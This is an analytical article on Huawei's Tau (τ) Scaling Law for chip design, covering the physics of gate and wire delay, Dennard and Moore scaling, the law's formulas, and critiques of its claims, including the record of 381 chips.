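# Huawei's Tau (τ) Scaling Law for Semiconductors

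## What problem is the Tau Scaling Law meant to solve?

The Tau (τ) Scaling Law is a principle for designing computer chips and the larger systems that contain them. The Chinese electronics company Huawei made it public on 25 May 2026. He Tingbo, who leads Huawei's semiconductor business (He is her family name), presented it in a keynote speech at the IEEE International Symposium on Circuits and Systems in Shanghai. Its idea is that engineers should judge progress by how much they shorten the time that signals and responses take, written as τ, instead of by how small they make their transistors.

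Huawei (2026) said on the day that it had designed and mass-produced 381 chips on this principle over the previous six years. It said its phone chips for the autumn would be the first to use LogicFolding, a method of spreading one circuit over stacked layers of silicon, and that by 2031 its high-end chips would reach a transistor density equivalent to that of a 1.4-nanometre process. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026), which appeared the same day, sets out the argument behind the announcement. It starts from the claim that smaller transistors no longer bring the gains they brought for some fifty years. Judging that claim, and seeing why the problem affects Huawei more than its rivals, requires a little physics, most of which engineers had worked out by the end of the 1970s.

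### Transistors, wires and the clock

The logic on a chip consists of transistors, tiny switches that a voltage turns on or off. A few transistors form a logic gate, which computes a simple function such as AND or NOT. Metal wires above the silicon, called the interconnect, carry the output of one gate to the input of the next.

A logic gate takes time to switch because it has to move charge. The wire at its output and the inputs of the gates that follow act as a capacitance C. The transistor that charges this capacitance to change the voltage acts roughly as a resistance R. Their product is the time constant τ = R × C, the time the voltage takes to move about 63% of the way to its new value. MIT's *Wires* (2005), a set of lecture slides, gives a typical example from an older process, in which a driving gate with a resistance of 3,000 ohms and a load of 25 femtofarads give a time constant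 of 75 picoseconds.

A clock signal keeps all this activity in step. At every tick, storage elements called flip-flops take in a new value and hold it. Between ticks, signals have to leave one row of flip-flops, pass through a chain of gates and wires, and settle at the next row. The slowest of these routes, called the critical path, limits the speed of every circuit on the same clock. If it takes 400 picoseconds, the clock cannot run faster than 2.5 gigahertz. According to He, the delay of this path depends mainly on the number of gates along it and the resistance and capacitance of its wires. A designer who cannot get faster transistors can still try to shorten the delay by reducing these.

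### What smaller transistors used to deliver

Gordon Moore's famous observation was about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until manufacturing defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number of components per chip that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore extrapolated it to 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years (Computer History Museum, *1965*), which is what most people now mean by Moore's Law.

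That rule is not about speed. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) linked smaller transistors to faster ones in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. They divided all the dimensions and voltages of an ordinary transistor by a factor κ, and multiplied the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by κ. The electric field inside the device, which is voltage over distance, then stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scale model of the large one.

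Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls by a factor of κ. Current also falls by a factor of κ. The time needed to charge the load is capacitance times voltage divided by current, or (1/κ × 1/κ) ÷ 1/κ = 1/κ, so the circuit is κ times faster. Power, which is voltage times current, and area both fall by a factor of κ², so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. Dennard and colleagues checked the rule for κ = 5 on two sets of transistors, with gate insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick. When they rescaled the axes by five, the measured curves nearly coincided.

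In practice κ was about 1.4 for each generation, as the US National Research Council's *Power Is Now Limiting Growth in Computing Performance* (2011) explains. Each generation therefore fit twice as many transistors in the same area, with about 30% less delay per gate and no more heat. While geometric scaling worked this well, it made little difference whether the industry measured progress in nanometres or picoseconds, because feature sizes and delays fell together.

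### Why the bargain failed around 2005

Voltage was the weak point, as Dennard and colleagues had already noted. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage. Below it, the current falls exponentially but does not reach zero, and the rate of that fall depends on temperature and does not improve as transistors shrink. Lowering the threshold by about a hundred millivolts lets about ten times as much current leak through a transistor that is supposed to be off. Slides from the National Research Council (2011) put the practical minimum for the threshold at 200 to 300 millivolts, and the supply voltage has to be at least three times as high.

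Once the voltage stops falling, heat per unit area rises with each generation. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) writes power density as the product of gates per unit area, capacitance per gate, clock rate and the square of the voltage. Under Dennard's rules, these terms change by factors of κ², 1/κ, κ and 1/κ² respectively, so power density stays constant. If the voltage is fixed, the last factor becomes 1 and power density grows by κ². With κ = 1.4, each generation would produce about twice as much heat per square millimetre as the one before.

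No cooling system could keep up with that for long. The National Research Council puts the limit of air cooling at about 130 watts per processor, and a phone is limited to a few watts because people hold it in their hands. Designers had made the problem worse by putting fewer gates between one row of flip-flops and the next, which for years let them raise clock rates faster than the transistors alone allowed. In the mid-2000s they largely stopped pursuing higher clock speeds and put several slower processor cores on each chip instead. He dates the break to around 2005.

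Transistors still continued to shrink. Engineers changed their shape, first to the FinFET, in which the controlling electrode wraps around a raised fin of silicon, and the industry kept announcing new process nodes. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, labelled with a length in nanometres that no longer matches any feature on the chip.

In *DeepScaleTool*, Sarangi and Baas (2021) fitted curves to published data, most of it from Intel, for the nodes from 130 nm to 7 nm. Over that span, transistor area shrank at least as fast as the classical rule predicts, but improvements in delay fell increasingly short of the rule. For the step from 10 nm to 7 nm, their model gives 37% less area but only 7.5% less delay, close to the figures that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, reported for its own process. This evidence from outside Huawei supports the company's premise that density has improved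 faster than speed. Sarangi and Baas attribute the poor progress in gate delay mainly to the wires.

### How delay depends on the length of a wire

A wire has resistance and capacitance all along its length. Call them r and c per millimetre. A wire of length L then has a total resistance of rL and a total capacitance of cL, and the product of the two is rcL². The wire's own delay is about half of this, because the charge that fills the near end passes through hardly any of the resistance:

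t ≈ ½ · r · c · L²

Doubling a wire's length quadruples its delay. Seitz derived the same square law from the diffusion equation, which also describes how heat spreads along a metal bar, in *Self-Timed VLSI Systems*, a paper for a Caltech conference in January 1979.

There is a well-known remedy. Designers break a long wire into pieces and put a small amplifier, called a repeater, between one piece and the next. With n pieces, and a delay of t_r in each repeater, the total is

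t ≈ ½ · r · c · L² / n + n · t_r

Splitting the wire into more pieces makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, at L · √(2 · r · c · t_r), so the delay now grows in proportion to the wire's length. In Seitz's example, a metal wire 10 mm long has a delay of 10 nanoseconds, and placing repeaters about every 1.5 mm reduces it to 3 nanoseconds.

However, repeaters add capacitance that has to be charged and discharged with every signal. Ho, Mai and Horowitz (2001), in *The Future of Wires*, calculated that repeaters placed for the least possible delay have a gate capacitance equal to 60% of the wire's own. A designer who accepts 13% more delay can use fewer, smaller repeaters and reduce the total capacitance by 30%, but a shorter wire is still better than a long one with repeaters.

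Suppose a wire becomes 30% shorter, which is roughly the reduction He reports for a representative processing core after Huawei folded it onto two layers. The wire's delay falls to 49% (0.7²) of its original value without repeaters, or to about 70% with ideally spaced repeaters.

The 49% figure covers only the delay caused by the wire's own resistance. The gate driving the wire must also charge the wire's capacitance through the gate's resistance, and that part of the delay shrinks only in proportion to length. In the MIT slides' example, adding a 1 mm wire to the circuit described earlier raises the delay from 75 to 591 picoseconds, of which 555 come from the driving gate's resistance and only 36 from the wire's. The same formula gives about 431 picoseconds for a 0.7 mm wire. That is 73% of the delay with the 1 mm wire, much closer to the linear case (70%) than to the quadratic one (49%).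 The example uses a process with 0.18-micrometre features. Wires on modern chips are far thinner, so their resistance matters more and the saving moves closer to the quadratic case.

A critical path also contains gates, which do not get faster when the wires get shorter. If wires account for half of a path's delay (an illustrative assumption), making them 30% shorter reduces the total delay to between 75% and 85% of its former value. That would still be a larger gain in speed than the last node in Sarangi and Baas's data brought, and it does not require smaller transistors.

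### Why shrinking hurts thin wires

A wire's resistance is inversely proportional to its cross-sectional area, so dividing both its width and thickness by κ multiplies its resistance per millimetre by κ². Its capacitance per millimetre hardly changes, because the wire has less surface but its neighbours are closer. The effect on delay then depends on whether the wire also gets shorter.

| Quantity | Change when dimensions and voltages shrink by κ | With κ = 1.4 |
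|---|---|---|
| Area of a circuit | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Delay of a gate | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Heat per unit area | 1 | 1.00 |
| Own delay of a wire that shortens by κ | 1 | 1.00 |
| Own delay of a wire that keeps its length, no repeaters | κ² | 1.96 |

When a circuit shrinks, its transistors switch faster, but the delay in its wires stays the same even though they get shorter. Dennard and colleagues described this in 1974, in the same paper in which they predicted faster transistors, and warned that it would be difficult to benefit from the faster switching when signals had to travel over long lines. The problem was minor at the time. Seitz calculated what would happen if feature sizes fell tenfold. The delay in a 10 mm metal wire would rise from 0.1 to 10 nanoseconds, while a transistor's switching time would fall from 0.25 to 0.025 nanoseconds. A signal would then take 400 switching times to cross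 the chip, up from less than half of one.

By the 1990s manufacturers had to deal with this in production. In *Interconnect scaling*, Bohr (1995) of Intel called interconnect the real limiter of high-performance chips. Packing wires more tightly improves density but worsens RC delay, the delay due to resistance and capacitance. Making wires taller helps, but mostly until they are about twice as tall as they are wide, and adding layers of wiring would help for only a few generations. Bohr concluded that the industry would need new conductors, new insulators and better circuit design. Copper later replaced aluminium, which gave a one-time reduction in resistance.

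Ho and colleagues thought the concern about wires was somewhat overstated. Most wires connect neighbouring gates within a block and shrink with it. The delay of these local wires roughly kept pace with the gates for several generations in their optimistic projection, but fell behind by a factor of about four over six generations in their pessimistic one. The serious problem was wires that run across the chip, because they stay the same length. Without repeaters, their delay relative to a gate's would double every generation. Even with repeaters, their delay per millimetre would rise from 55 picoseconds at the 0.18-micrometre generation to around 80 at 0.035. Ho and colleagues expected designers to handle this by allowing long-distance signals several clock cycles to arrive.

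Their 2001 projections ended at 35 nanometres, well short of today's chips. The researchers also mentioned two effects that become severe in very thin wires: copper needs a lining that takes up part of the cross-section, and electrons scatter off the wire's edges. A quarter of a century later, He writes that the resistance and capacitance of local wires add several times as much delay as the transistor's own switching. If so, short wires, which looked harmless in 2001, are now a significant source of delay. Data from Sarangi and Baas, who had no stake in Huawei's argument, lend this some support but cannot separate the effects of short and long wires.

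### Huawei after 2020

Every chipmaker faces these limits, but the others can still have chips made on the next node. Huawei designs chips but relies on foundries, which manufacture them to order, and in 2020 US export controls cut it off from the leading ones. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), a Bloomberg report from the day of the speech, cites He Tingbo as saying that Huawei's progress along Moore's Law levelled off at that point. Her team then turned to time as its measure of progress.

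The obstacle is that China has no access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography equipment, which the Dutch company ASML supplies. In lithography, chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the silicon, and shorter wavelengths produce finer lines. EUV equipment uses light of 13.5 nanometres, while deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment for advanced chips uses 193. A factory can still use DUV to make lines finer than a single exposure permits by splitting a pattern over several rounds of processing, but every additional round costs money and adds a chance of misalignment. Fortune notes that Huawei has filed patents on a fourfold version of this technique.

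Sources disagree on how far DUV can go. Fortune reports an industry consensus that mass production at 5 nm and beyond needs EUV. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) treats everything past 7 nm as out of reach without EUV. If so, Huawei is limited to roughly the 7 nm class. The Bloomberg report put Huawei and its manufacturing partner, the Chinese foundry SMIC, about five years behind TSMC.

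An old process node is harder to work around in a phone than in a data centre, where a company can make up for slower chips by installing more of them and paying for the electricity. In a phone, as He observes, a single chip has to do everything on a few watts, and there is no room for a second chip or a fan. After 2020, her team had to work out how to keep improving that chip every year even though its transistors would stay much the same.

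By He Tingbo's own account, Huawei still increased density by around 55% over three years through geometric shrinking during the levelling-off, before it had a folded chip to sell. Clock speed rose much less. The performance core of Huawei's main phone processor ran at 2.6 gigahertz in 2023, 2.65 in 2024 and 2.75 in 2025, a gain of less than 6% in two years.

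## What does the law state, and in what sense is it a law?

In those years Huawei's phone chips became much denser but only slightly faster. He Tingbo argues that speed was always what mattered. Smaller transistors were useful because they switched faster, denser wiring because signals travelled shorter distances, and higher integration because data crossed fewer boundaries. In her view, shrinking was only a way to save time, and engineers who can no longer shrink components should look for other ways. She proposes defining a characteristic time τ for every layer of an electronic system and making its reduction the main goal of design.

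### Four layers of delay

The central formula of He's paper is

τ = f(τ_transistor, τ_circuit, τ_chip, τ_system)

Each layer's time combines the times of the layers beneath it with the time added by its own organisation and communication. These times range from picoseconds, for a transistor to switch, to seconds, for a data centre to complete a job, a factor of about 10¹². The distances range from nanometres to kilometres, a similar factor.

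At the transistor layer, τ is the switching delay. Manufacturers can reduce it by stretching or compressing the silicon crystal so that charge moves through it more easily. They can also insulate the gate, the transistor's controlling electrode, with a "high-κ" material, which strengthens the gate's control without making the insulator so thin that it leaks. (This κ is a property of the material, unrelated to Dennard's scaling factor.) Earlier Huawei products used both techniques, according to Silicon Semiconductor's report on the keynote, *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026). A newer option is the gate-all-around transistor, in which the gate surrounds the current's path. He also counts the short local wires as part of this layer.

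At the circuit layer, τ is the RC delay along a signal's path. Lower-resistance metals reduce it, as do "low-κ" insulators, which lower the capacitance between neighbouring wires. He considers shorter wires the most important way to reduce the delay, and LogicFolding shortens them by stacking the circuit.

For the chip as a whole, τ is the time needed to compute a result or fetch data from memory. The architect affects it by choosing how many steps to split an instruction into, how much fast memory to place near the processor cores, and how to connect the blocks. In a system of many chips, τ is the time a message takes from end to end, plus the time machines spend waiting for one another. Engineers can shorten it by changing which machines connect directly or by simplifying the protocols, the rules for packaging and exchanging data.

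One layer builds on another. For example, Huawei stated in the keynote that wires and communication account for more than 70% of the access time in a modern one-megabit block of SRAM, the fast memory on a processor chip. Shortening the wires is a circuit-layer change that also reduces memory delay at the chip layer.

However, τ means something different at higher levels. In a simple circuit, it is exactly resistance times capacitance (R × C). Resistance and capacitance don't determine how long a message takes to cross a data centre, because the message also waits in queues and passes through software. The four quantities are alike only in that engineers can measure them in seconds.

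Even Huawei's own texts differ on what to measure at the chip level. In He's paper, τ is the delay of computing and of reaching memory, but in Huawei's statement of the same day, the aim is a shorter end-to-end execution time. Execution time also depends on how many operations a program contains and how many run at once, so a designer could shorten it without changing either of the delays in the paper.

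### How fast τ is supposed to fall

He adds a rule for progress from one generation to the next:

τ(n+1) = τ(n) / α

The factor α depends on the application. He gives three values, each a yearly rate, in the 25 May version of the paper. The other columns follow from these values by arithmetic.

| Application | α per year | Time for τ to halve | Reduction over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and other mobile devices with little power | about 1.3 | 2.6 years | 3.7 times |
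| Safety-critical autonomous systems | about 1.5 | 1.7 years | 7.6 times |
| AI workloads | up to 10 | 3.6 months | up to 100,000 times |

To reach the value for phones, Huawei would have to improve them faster than shrinking alone improved gates when it worked best, and do so with transistors that hardly change. Under Dennard's rules, gate delay fell by a factor of about 1.4 per generation, or about 1.18 per year if a generation took two years. Clock speed rises by only about 13% in the first folded generation, so memory, software and parallel work have to contribute the rest.

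The AI value of α, a factor of 10 per year, cannot hold for long if τ means the delay of a signal or a message. At that rate, a one-second response would take one picosecond after twelve years, which spans the theory's whole range of timescales. The speed of light would stop the improvement much earlier. He reports that a processor in Huawei's newest systems can reach memory on another machine in about 100 nanoseconds, in which time light travels about 20 metres through glass fibre. One more year at α = 10 would cut the delay to 10 nanoseconds, enough for light to travel only 2 metres, even with no time allowed for the electronics at either end.

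He's justification for the high value suggests a different meaning of τ. She says that throughput, the amount of work done per second, translates directly into economic value in AI. On that reading, τ is the average time per unit of work, which a company can reduce by buying more chips, even if no signal travels any faster.

Other figures in the paper also make a factor of 10 per year look exceptional. By He's estimate, total computing power in AI has grown by about six orders of magnitude over the past decade, or a factor of 4 per year. She projects that hardware integration will grow more than 100-fold between 2026 and 2035, or roughly 1.7 times per year. If integration contributes a factor of 1.7, everything else, including software and the number of chips, would have to contribute a factor of about 6 for τ to fall tenfold in a year. She does not break down the tenfold figure.

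### What the formulas leave open

He does not specify the function f, and its form matters in practice. Suppose a job requires 60 milliseconds of computing and 40 milliseconds of passing messages. If the machine does one after the other, the job takes 100 milliseconds, and halving the message time saves 20. If it does both at once, the job takes 60 milliseconds, and halving the message time saves nothing. Both cases occur in Huawei's products. Silicon Semiconductor reports that the company designs its systems for training AI models to overlap communication with computation, but gives more priority to quick responses in its systems for running finished models.

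Amdahl's law, a rule of 1967 about parallel computing, is an example of a formula that does specify its function. If a fraction p of a program's running time can be made s times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p = 0.6 and s = 2, the gain is 1.43, and anyone can check it with a stopwatch. In her September paper, He presents τ scaling as the counterpart of Amdahl's law in hardware, on the grounds that only a small part of a chip's circuitry has to run at top speed. That is a plausible claim about chips, but she gives no formula into which an engineer could put that fraction to obtain a new τ.

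The rule for α has a different weakness: it holds for any series of times, because α is defined as the old τ divided by the new one. It makes a prediction only if the value of α and the thing to be timed are both fixed in advance. He Tingbo bases her three values of α on production experience. The May paper gives clock speeds for the phone processor and a before-and-after figure for reaching remote memory, but it does not include a series of τ measurements from which a reader could recalculate α, or state how many of the 381 chips each value is based on. *Huawei chip chief proposes Tau Law V2 centered on time-based scaling* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the second version, published in July, as a framework that rests on internal production claims.

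The number of values of α is also unclear. DIGITIMES's *Huawei deploys Tau Law in base-station design* (2026) reports that Huawei has extended the law to base stations, the equipment that connects phones to a mobile network. Base stations do not fit any of He's three categories.

Measurement is difficult too, even at the circuit layer, where the physics is simplest. Circuit designers often deliberately measure delay in FO4 instead of seconds. One FO4 is the delay of an inverter (the simplest logic gate) driving four copies of itself. If that delay is 10 picoseconds, a critical path of 400 picoseconds has a length of 40 FO4. A better design would lower this count. Moving the same design to a faster process might reduce the path to 320 picoseconds, but the count would stay close to 40 because the inverter would also be faster.

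*COMPOSE* (2026), a paper on reconfigurable processors, compares timing paths in a 12 nm and a 40 nm process. It concludes that delays in picoseconds tie a model to one process, while lengths in FO4 stay roughly comparable across processes and help separate the effects of design from those of manufacturing. One step of its own method still uses absolute delays, taken from the finished layout in the target process. Measurements in seconds show how long a user waits, but not whether the designers or the foundry deserve the credit for an improvement, which matters for a company that says it has progressed through design alone.

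Parallel hardware further complicates what τ measures. In September, He reported that the AI unit of the new folded phone chip could match its predecessor's output at a clock frequency 63% lower. Each clock cycle takes 2.7 times as long, but the unit keeps up because more circuits work in parallel. τ has therefore risen sharply if it means the clock period, but has not changed if it means the time per unit of work. She counts the result as a success because the slower clock allows a lower voltage and saves power, and she describes it as spending time that folding had gained. This is sensible engineering, but she also writes that τ governs frequency, latency, bandwidth and throughput alike, and here the frequency fell by almost two thirds while the throughput stayed the same.

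### A law, a target or a method?

Huawei's descriptions vary. Its press statement introduces "a new principle", and Silicon Semiconductor reports that the keynote ended by presenting a universal scaling law, although the paper says that α is specific to each application. In September, He called τ scaling both a law of electronic systems and a campaign to reduce τ with every generation. Some outside observers describe it more modestly. heise online's *Chip lithography* calls it an alternative evaluation method, and the analyst Kitty Fok, cited by Fortune, regards it as a summary of current industry trends.

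τ scaling is not a law of nature, but neither is Moore's Law, which began as a trend that Moore noticed and extended. Moore did, however, name a quantity that anyone could count, the number of components on a chip, and set a figure and a date for it. His claim was precise enough that people could revise it and later see it weaken. Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* puts the doubling time in the last decade or so at about three years instead of two. Meanwhile, the observation had also become a target. He Tingbo calls it an industry compact, on which companies throughout computing built their plans, and she wants τ to take over that role.

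Dennard's rules have a stronger basis because they follow from the physics of the transistor. A single number, κ, determines the changes in delay, current, power and area together. Their conditions are also explicit, so when the voltage could no longer fall, engineers could calculate the effect on heat. An engineer who knows only that α is 1.3 can't calculate the area, cost or power of the next chip. He herself calls τ scaling a time law, not an energy law.

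The phone value is the easiest to test. Someone could time a fixed set of tasks on the phone chip of 2026 and again on the chip of 2031. At α = 1.3, the later chip should need 27% of the time the earlier one took. If it needed half, the actual rate would have been 1.15 per year, and the predicted 1.3 would have been wrong. The AI value is harder to refute because "up to 10" is compatible with any slower rate.

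The paper also contains one condition that engineers can check circuit by circuit. Every vertical connection in a stacked chip adds resistance and capacitance, so the time saved through shorter wires and effective scaling must exceed the time lost in the vertical connections. According to the paper, critical paths in phone chips and memory already meet this condition, but other workloads may not. A stacked circuit that was slower than its flat equivalent would fail the test, which would show that folding did not suit that circuit. It would not refute the broader principle, because folding is only one of many ways to reduce τ.

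This flexibility is the main reason to hesitate over the word "law". A gain at any layer can support it, and engineers who fall short at one layer can turn to another. He does require that an improvement at a single layer also shorten the time of the whole system. That excludes cosmetic gains, but there is no agreed way to time the whole system, so Huawei decides for itself which gains qualify. The semiconductor analyst Ian Cutress raised a related complaint within days of the speech. Wccftech's *Cut Off From EUV By US Sanctions, Huawei Is Redefining Moore’s Law* reports that he thought the announcement compared unrelated aspects of a chip's performance.

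On present evidence, the rule for α is a target Huawei has set for itself, and the four-layer formula is a method for organising design work. Neither is a law in Dennard's sense, and the target, unlike Moore's law, is not yet tied to a quantity that can be counted.

### One unit for every layer

The method has a better claim to be useful, and He relies mainly on it to defend τ. She answers the charge that τ merely renames existing measures by saying that it is the same measure at every layer, so process engineers, circuit designers and system architects can discuss one quantity in the same units. She writes that today's design software treats area, timing and power as separate objectives, and that the response time of the whole system is whatever results from them.

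Suppose a circuit designer can take 10 picoseconds off every clock cycle, and a network engineer can take one microsecond off every message. The network engineer's saving is 100,000 times as large, but in a job with a billion cycles and a thousand messages, the designer saves 10 milliseconds in total and the network engineer saves one. If the job had 100,000 messages instead, the network engineer would save 100 milliseconds and should get the funding. A common unit makes this comparison possible, but the comparison also requires the number of cycles and messages in the job, which f would have to contain.

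Cang Wei, a vice president of Xpeedic Technology, told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN that the law gives engineers and designers "one ruler", but added that China would need stronger software for designing whole systems. Futurum Group's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership of Intel* calls the law the most coherent theoretical framing yet for the period after Moore's Law.

A single unit cannot settle every trade-off, however. To illustrate cooperation between layers, He describes an optical link for AI systems. Huawei's engineers left out a power-hungry signal processor and accepted more transmission errors, which the communication protocol tolerates. The design sacrifices performance in one layer to benefit the whole system, but the benefits He lists are lower power, lower cost and simpler integration, none of which is measured in units of time.

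To make the method practical, He proposes a new kind of test, the τ-profile benchmark. She describes Linpack, SPEC and MLPerf, three standard tests of computer performance, as giving a single number per workload. SPEC's speed tests and MLPerf's training tests already measure elapsed time, so the new part would be the breakdown by layer. For each layer, a τ-profile would list the largest delay and the remaining room for improvement. The layer with the dominant τ is then, in He's words, "by definition, the next investment".

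The layer that takes the most time is not necessarily the best place to invest. In a hypothetical profile, the chip layer might take 60% of the time and engineers could remove a tenth of it, while the system layer takes 30% and they could remove half. Work on the chip would save 6% of the total, and work on the system would save 15%. Choosing the chip because it has the largest delay would be a mistake, even before accounting for costs. The profile would still be valuable because it would reveal the mistake by showing how much each layer's time could be cut.

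Huawei has not yet adopted the format for its own showcase. He Tingbo's September charts compare the new phone chip with its predecessor by performance, frequency, voltage, power and power density, but don't break down delays by layer. She acknowledges that no single company can produce the necessary standards, benchmarks and design tools. Moore's Law could coordinate the industry because competing companies and their suppliers all planned by it. Futurum Group asks whether toolmakers and other foundries will build for τ or leave it as an internal practice at Huawei. It also points out that the export controls that led Huawei to τ restrict its work with the Western firms whose support it would need.

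## How does Huawei set the law against Moore's Law, and what in it is new?

τ could replace Moore's Law only if other companies agreed that shrinking transistors no longer brings enough benefit. Huawei argues that shrinking was only a way to save time and now saves little, so engineers should aim to reduce time directly and keep shrinking as one technique among several. The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but saving time was only part of the reason for shrinking, and the claim that shrinking no longer brings enough benefit is truer for Huawei than for its rivals.

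### What shrinking was for

Moore's Law "was never fundamentally about geometry", He writes. Moore's 1965 article was about the cost of a component, so historically the law was not about time either.

Smaller transistors were cheaper, switched faster and used less energy each time they switched. A company that cared only about cost and one that cared only about speed could both wait for the same next node, which helps explain how Moore's Law coordinated a whole industry. τ measures only the gain in speed. In September, when He listed the benefits of shrinking transistors, she named "faster switching, shorter response times, higher clock frequencies" but not cost.

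The omission of cost matters because LogicFolding could make each transistor more expensive. A two-layer chip needs two pieces of processed silicon where a flat chip needs one. Huawei reports that its first folded chip holds 55% more transistors per square millimetre, measured from above. If each layer costs as much to make as a flat chip's single layer, the silicon behind each transistor becomes about 30% more expensive (2 ÷ 1.55 ≈ 1.29). Bonding the layers and discarding the chips that bonding spoils add to the cost. He calls the roadmap economically viable but gives no costs.

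A reader replying to Nenni's *The Truth Behind Huawei's 1.4nm LogicFolding Claim* on the engineers' forum SemiWiki compared folding with flash memory, where taller stacks have lowered the cost per gigabyte, but suspected that logic chips would not save as much. The suspicion is reasonable because flash makers etch through a whole stack of layers at once, so each extra layer adds little cost, whereas every layer of a folded processor goes through the full production process on its own wafer.

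### Why the returns fell

He's case that shrinking no longer pays rests partly on physics and partly on money. The physical argument begins with an effect called velocity saturation. In a moderate electric field, charge moves through silicon at a speed proportional to the field, which is voltage divided by length. The time it needs to cross a transistor's channel of length L is then

t = L / v = L² / (μ · V)

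where V is the voltage and μ the mobility, a measure of how readily charge moves through the crystal. Halving the length at the same voltage cuts the time to a quarter. In a strong field, however, electrons stop speeding up once they reach roughly 100 kilometres per second. The time becomes L divided by that fixed speed, so halving the length only halves the time. A channel of 20 nanometres takes about 0.2 picoseconds to cross.

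When the voltage stopped falling in the mid-2000s, the square law would have made transistors about twice as fast with each generation, instead of the 1.4 times that Dennard's rules gave. Saturation brought the figure back to 1.4. Because that is no worse than the gain under Dennard's rules, saturation alone cannot explain why progress flattened. He's argument therefore depends mostly on her other physical point, the growing resistance and capacitance of the short local wires.

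She puts the cost of designing a single 2 nm chip at more than a billion dollars. Masks are expensive, design rules have become more complicated, and depreciation on EUV machines now dominates the cost of a wafer. She says the cost per transistor has stopped falling and is rising at the leading edge. This can happen even while density improves. If a new node fits 1.6 times as many transistors on a wafer but the wafer costs 1.6 times as much, each transistor costs the same as before. The design cost also favours large buyers, since a billion dollars adds $10 to each phone when spread over 100 million phones but $200 when spread over five million.

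The cost argument is the more damaging one for Moore's Law, because Moore wrote about cost. But τ scaling does not obviously solve the cost problem, since a second layer of silicon also adds cost. It is also uncertain how far speed has flattened for companies that can still buy newer nodes. The measurements by Sarangi and Baas support He up to 7 nm, but their data end there, and her claim is about later nodes.

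### A successor, or the only road open to Huawei?

The paper presents τ scaling as "the successor to geometric Moore scaling". Its abstract adds that no scaling principle since Dennard's had given the entire computing stack a shared target, a sentence He kept in the July version. The press picked up the claim that τ scaling replaces Moore's Law, as in Yicai Global's headline *Huawei Proposes Tau Scaling Law to Replace Moore’s Law in Chip Industry*. But Lin's *Huawei proposes “Tau scaling law” to extend chip advances beyond Moore’s law* called it an alternative method for a time when Moore's Law is harder to sustain.

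He Tingbo was more specific in the keynote itself, saying "Geometric scaling plateaued for us six years ago," according to Silicon Semiconductor. The plateau she describes began with export controls, and Huawei's competitors did not share it.

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, went further in July. *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Cao, 2026) reports his remarks, which appeared on the company's intranet and then in the state-backed Science and Technology Daily. Ren called the law "the only path forward for Huawei to break the siege" and said that tens of thousands of employees had spent six years working it out. He said that other manufacturers have several paths to choose from, and that the aim was "not to disrupt or replace anything". The remarks are also the preface to a book on Huawei's management by Tian Tao, a consultant to the company.

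Liao Heng, Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist, combined the two accounts in an interview that China Daily's *Tau Scaling Law to rewrite rules for chip performance growth* (2026) summarizes. He said that everyone is running out of room to shrink transistors because they are now almost as small as atoms. That is an exaggeration, because even the newest transistors are tens of nanometres across and a silicon atom measures about a fifth of a nanometre. Liao also said that Western companies have roadmaps for several more years because they have ASML's machines, and that Huawei had to be more creative because it cannot buy those machines.

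If Ren and Liao are right that other companies can keep shrinking transistors, τ scaling has not yet replaced Moore's Law, but it has given Huawei a way to keep improving its chips without the next node. IMD's *Huawei’s innovation strategy as old rules stop working* (2026) cites a senior industry source, speaking to the Chinese magazine Caixin, who expects the rest of the industry to follow as Moore's Law slows and thinks sanctions merely forced China to start early. That may turn out to be true, but a company with access to EUV can shrink its transistors as well as stack its chips.

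He's scheme does not really require a choice either. She lists newer transistors among the ways to reduce τ, so if Huawei obtained EUV machines, it could use them and count the gain as τ scaling. Although Huawei emphasizes time, its best-known target for 2031 is a transistor density. If it had fully switched to measuring progress by time, it might have announced a target for response time instead.

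### The 381 chips

Huawei supports the law with a record of chips that began well before it named the law. Evertiq's *Huawei proposes Tau Scaling Law as successor to Moore's Law* (2026) reports the company's claim that its 381 chips were "based on" the law. The chips include processors for phones, data centres and cars, according to IMD. The paper by He dates them from May 2020 to May 2026, an average of more than one new chip a week.

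The paper's wording is weaker than the announcement's. It draws "lessons from" the 381 chips, which engineers could do even if nobody had designed those chips with the lessons in mind.

None of the 381 chips can have used LogicFolding, which first appeared in the Kirin phone chips of autumn 2026. In May, He listed that year's Kirin as existing silicon, but only its flat predecessors as in mass production. Those predecessors don't fit the law well, because ordinary shrinking made them much denser while their clock speeds hardly rose. While Huawei was supposedly designing for time, its best-known chips improved mainly through the shrinking that He wants the industry to leave behind.

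Huawei's AI systems are a better example, because there engineers do seem to have set out to reduce delay. He reports that a new communication protocol cut the time to reach memory on another machine by a factor of about 500.

The number of other chips that belong with the AI systems depends on what "based on" means. Every designer of a clocked chip has to fit the critical path within the clock period, so on a loose reading most of the world's processors would qualify. On a stricter reading, Huawei would need to have set a τ target for a chip before designing it and checked the result afterwards. The May paper contains no such targets for the 381 chips.

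Huawei's engineers most likely changed their priorities after 2020, collected many ways of cutting delay, and gave the collection a name in 2026. That would not be improper, since Moore's 1965 observation was also called a law only later. If so, the figure of 381 shows how much Huawei built under sanctions but is little evidence of whether the law helped.

### What engineers had stacked before

Chinese speakers call the Tau Scaling Law the Tao law, after 韬, the character Huawei chose for the Greek letter. *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, a TechInsights newsletter that the firm's vice chair Dan Hutcheson wrote in the week of the keynote, mentions a "He's Law", which it treats as a companion to the Tau Scaling Law.

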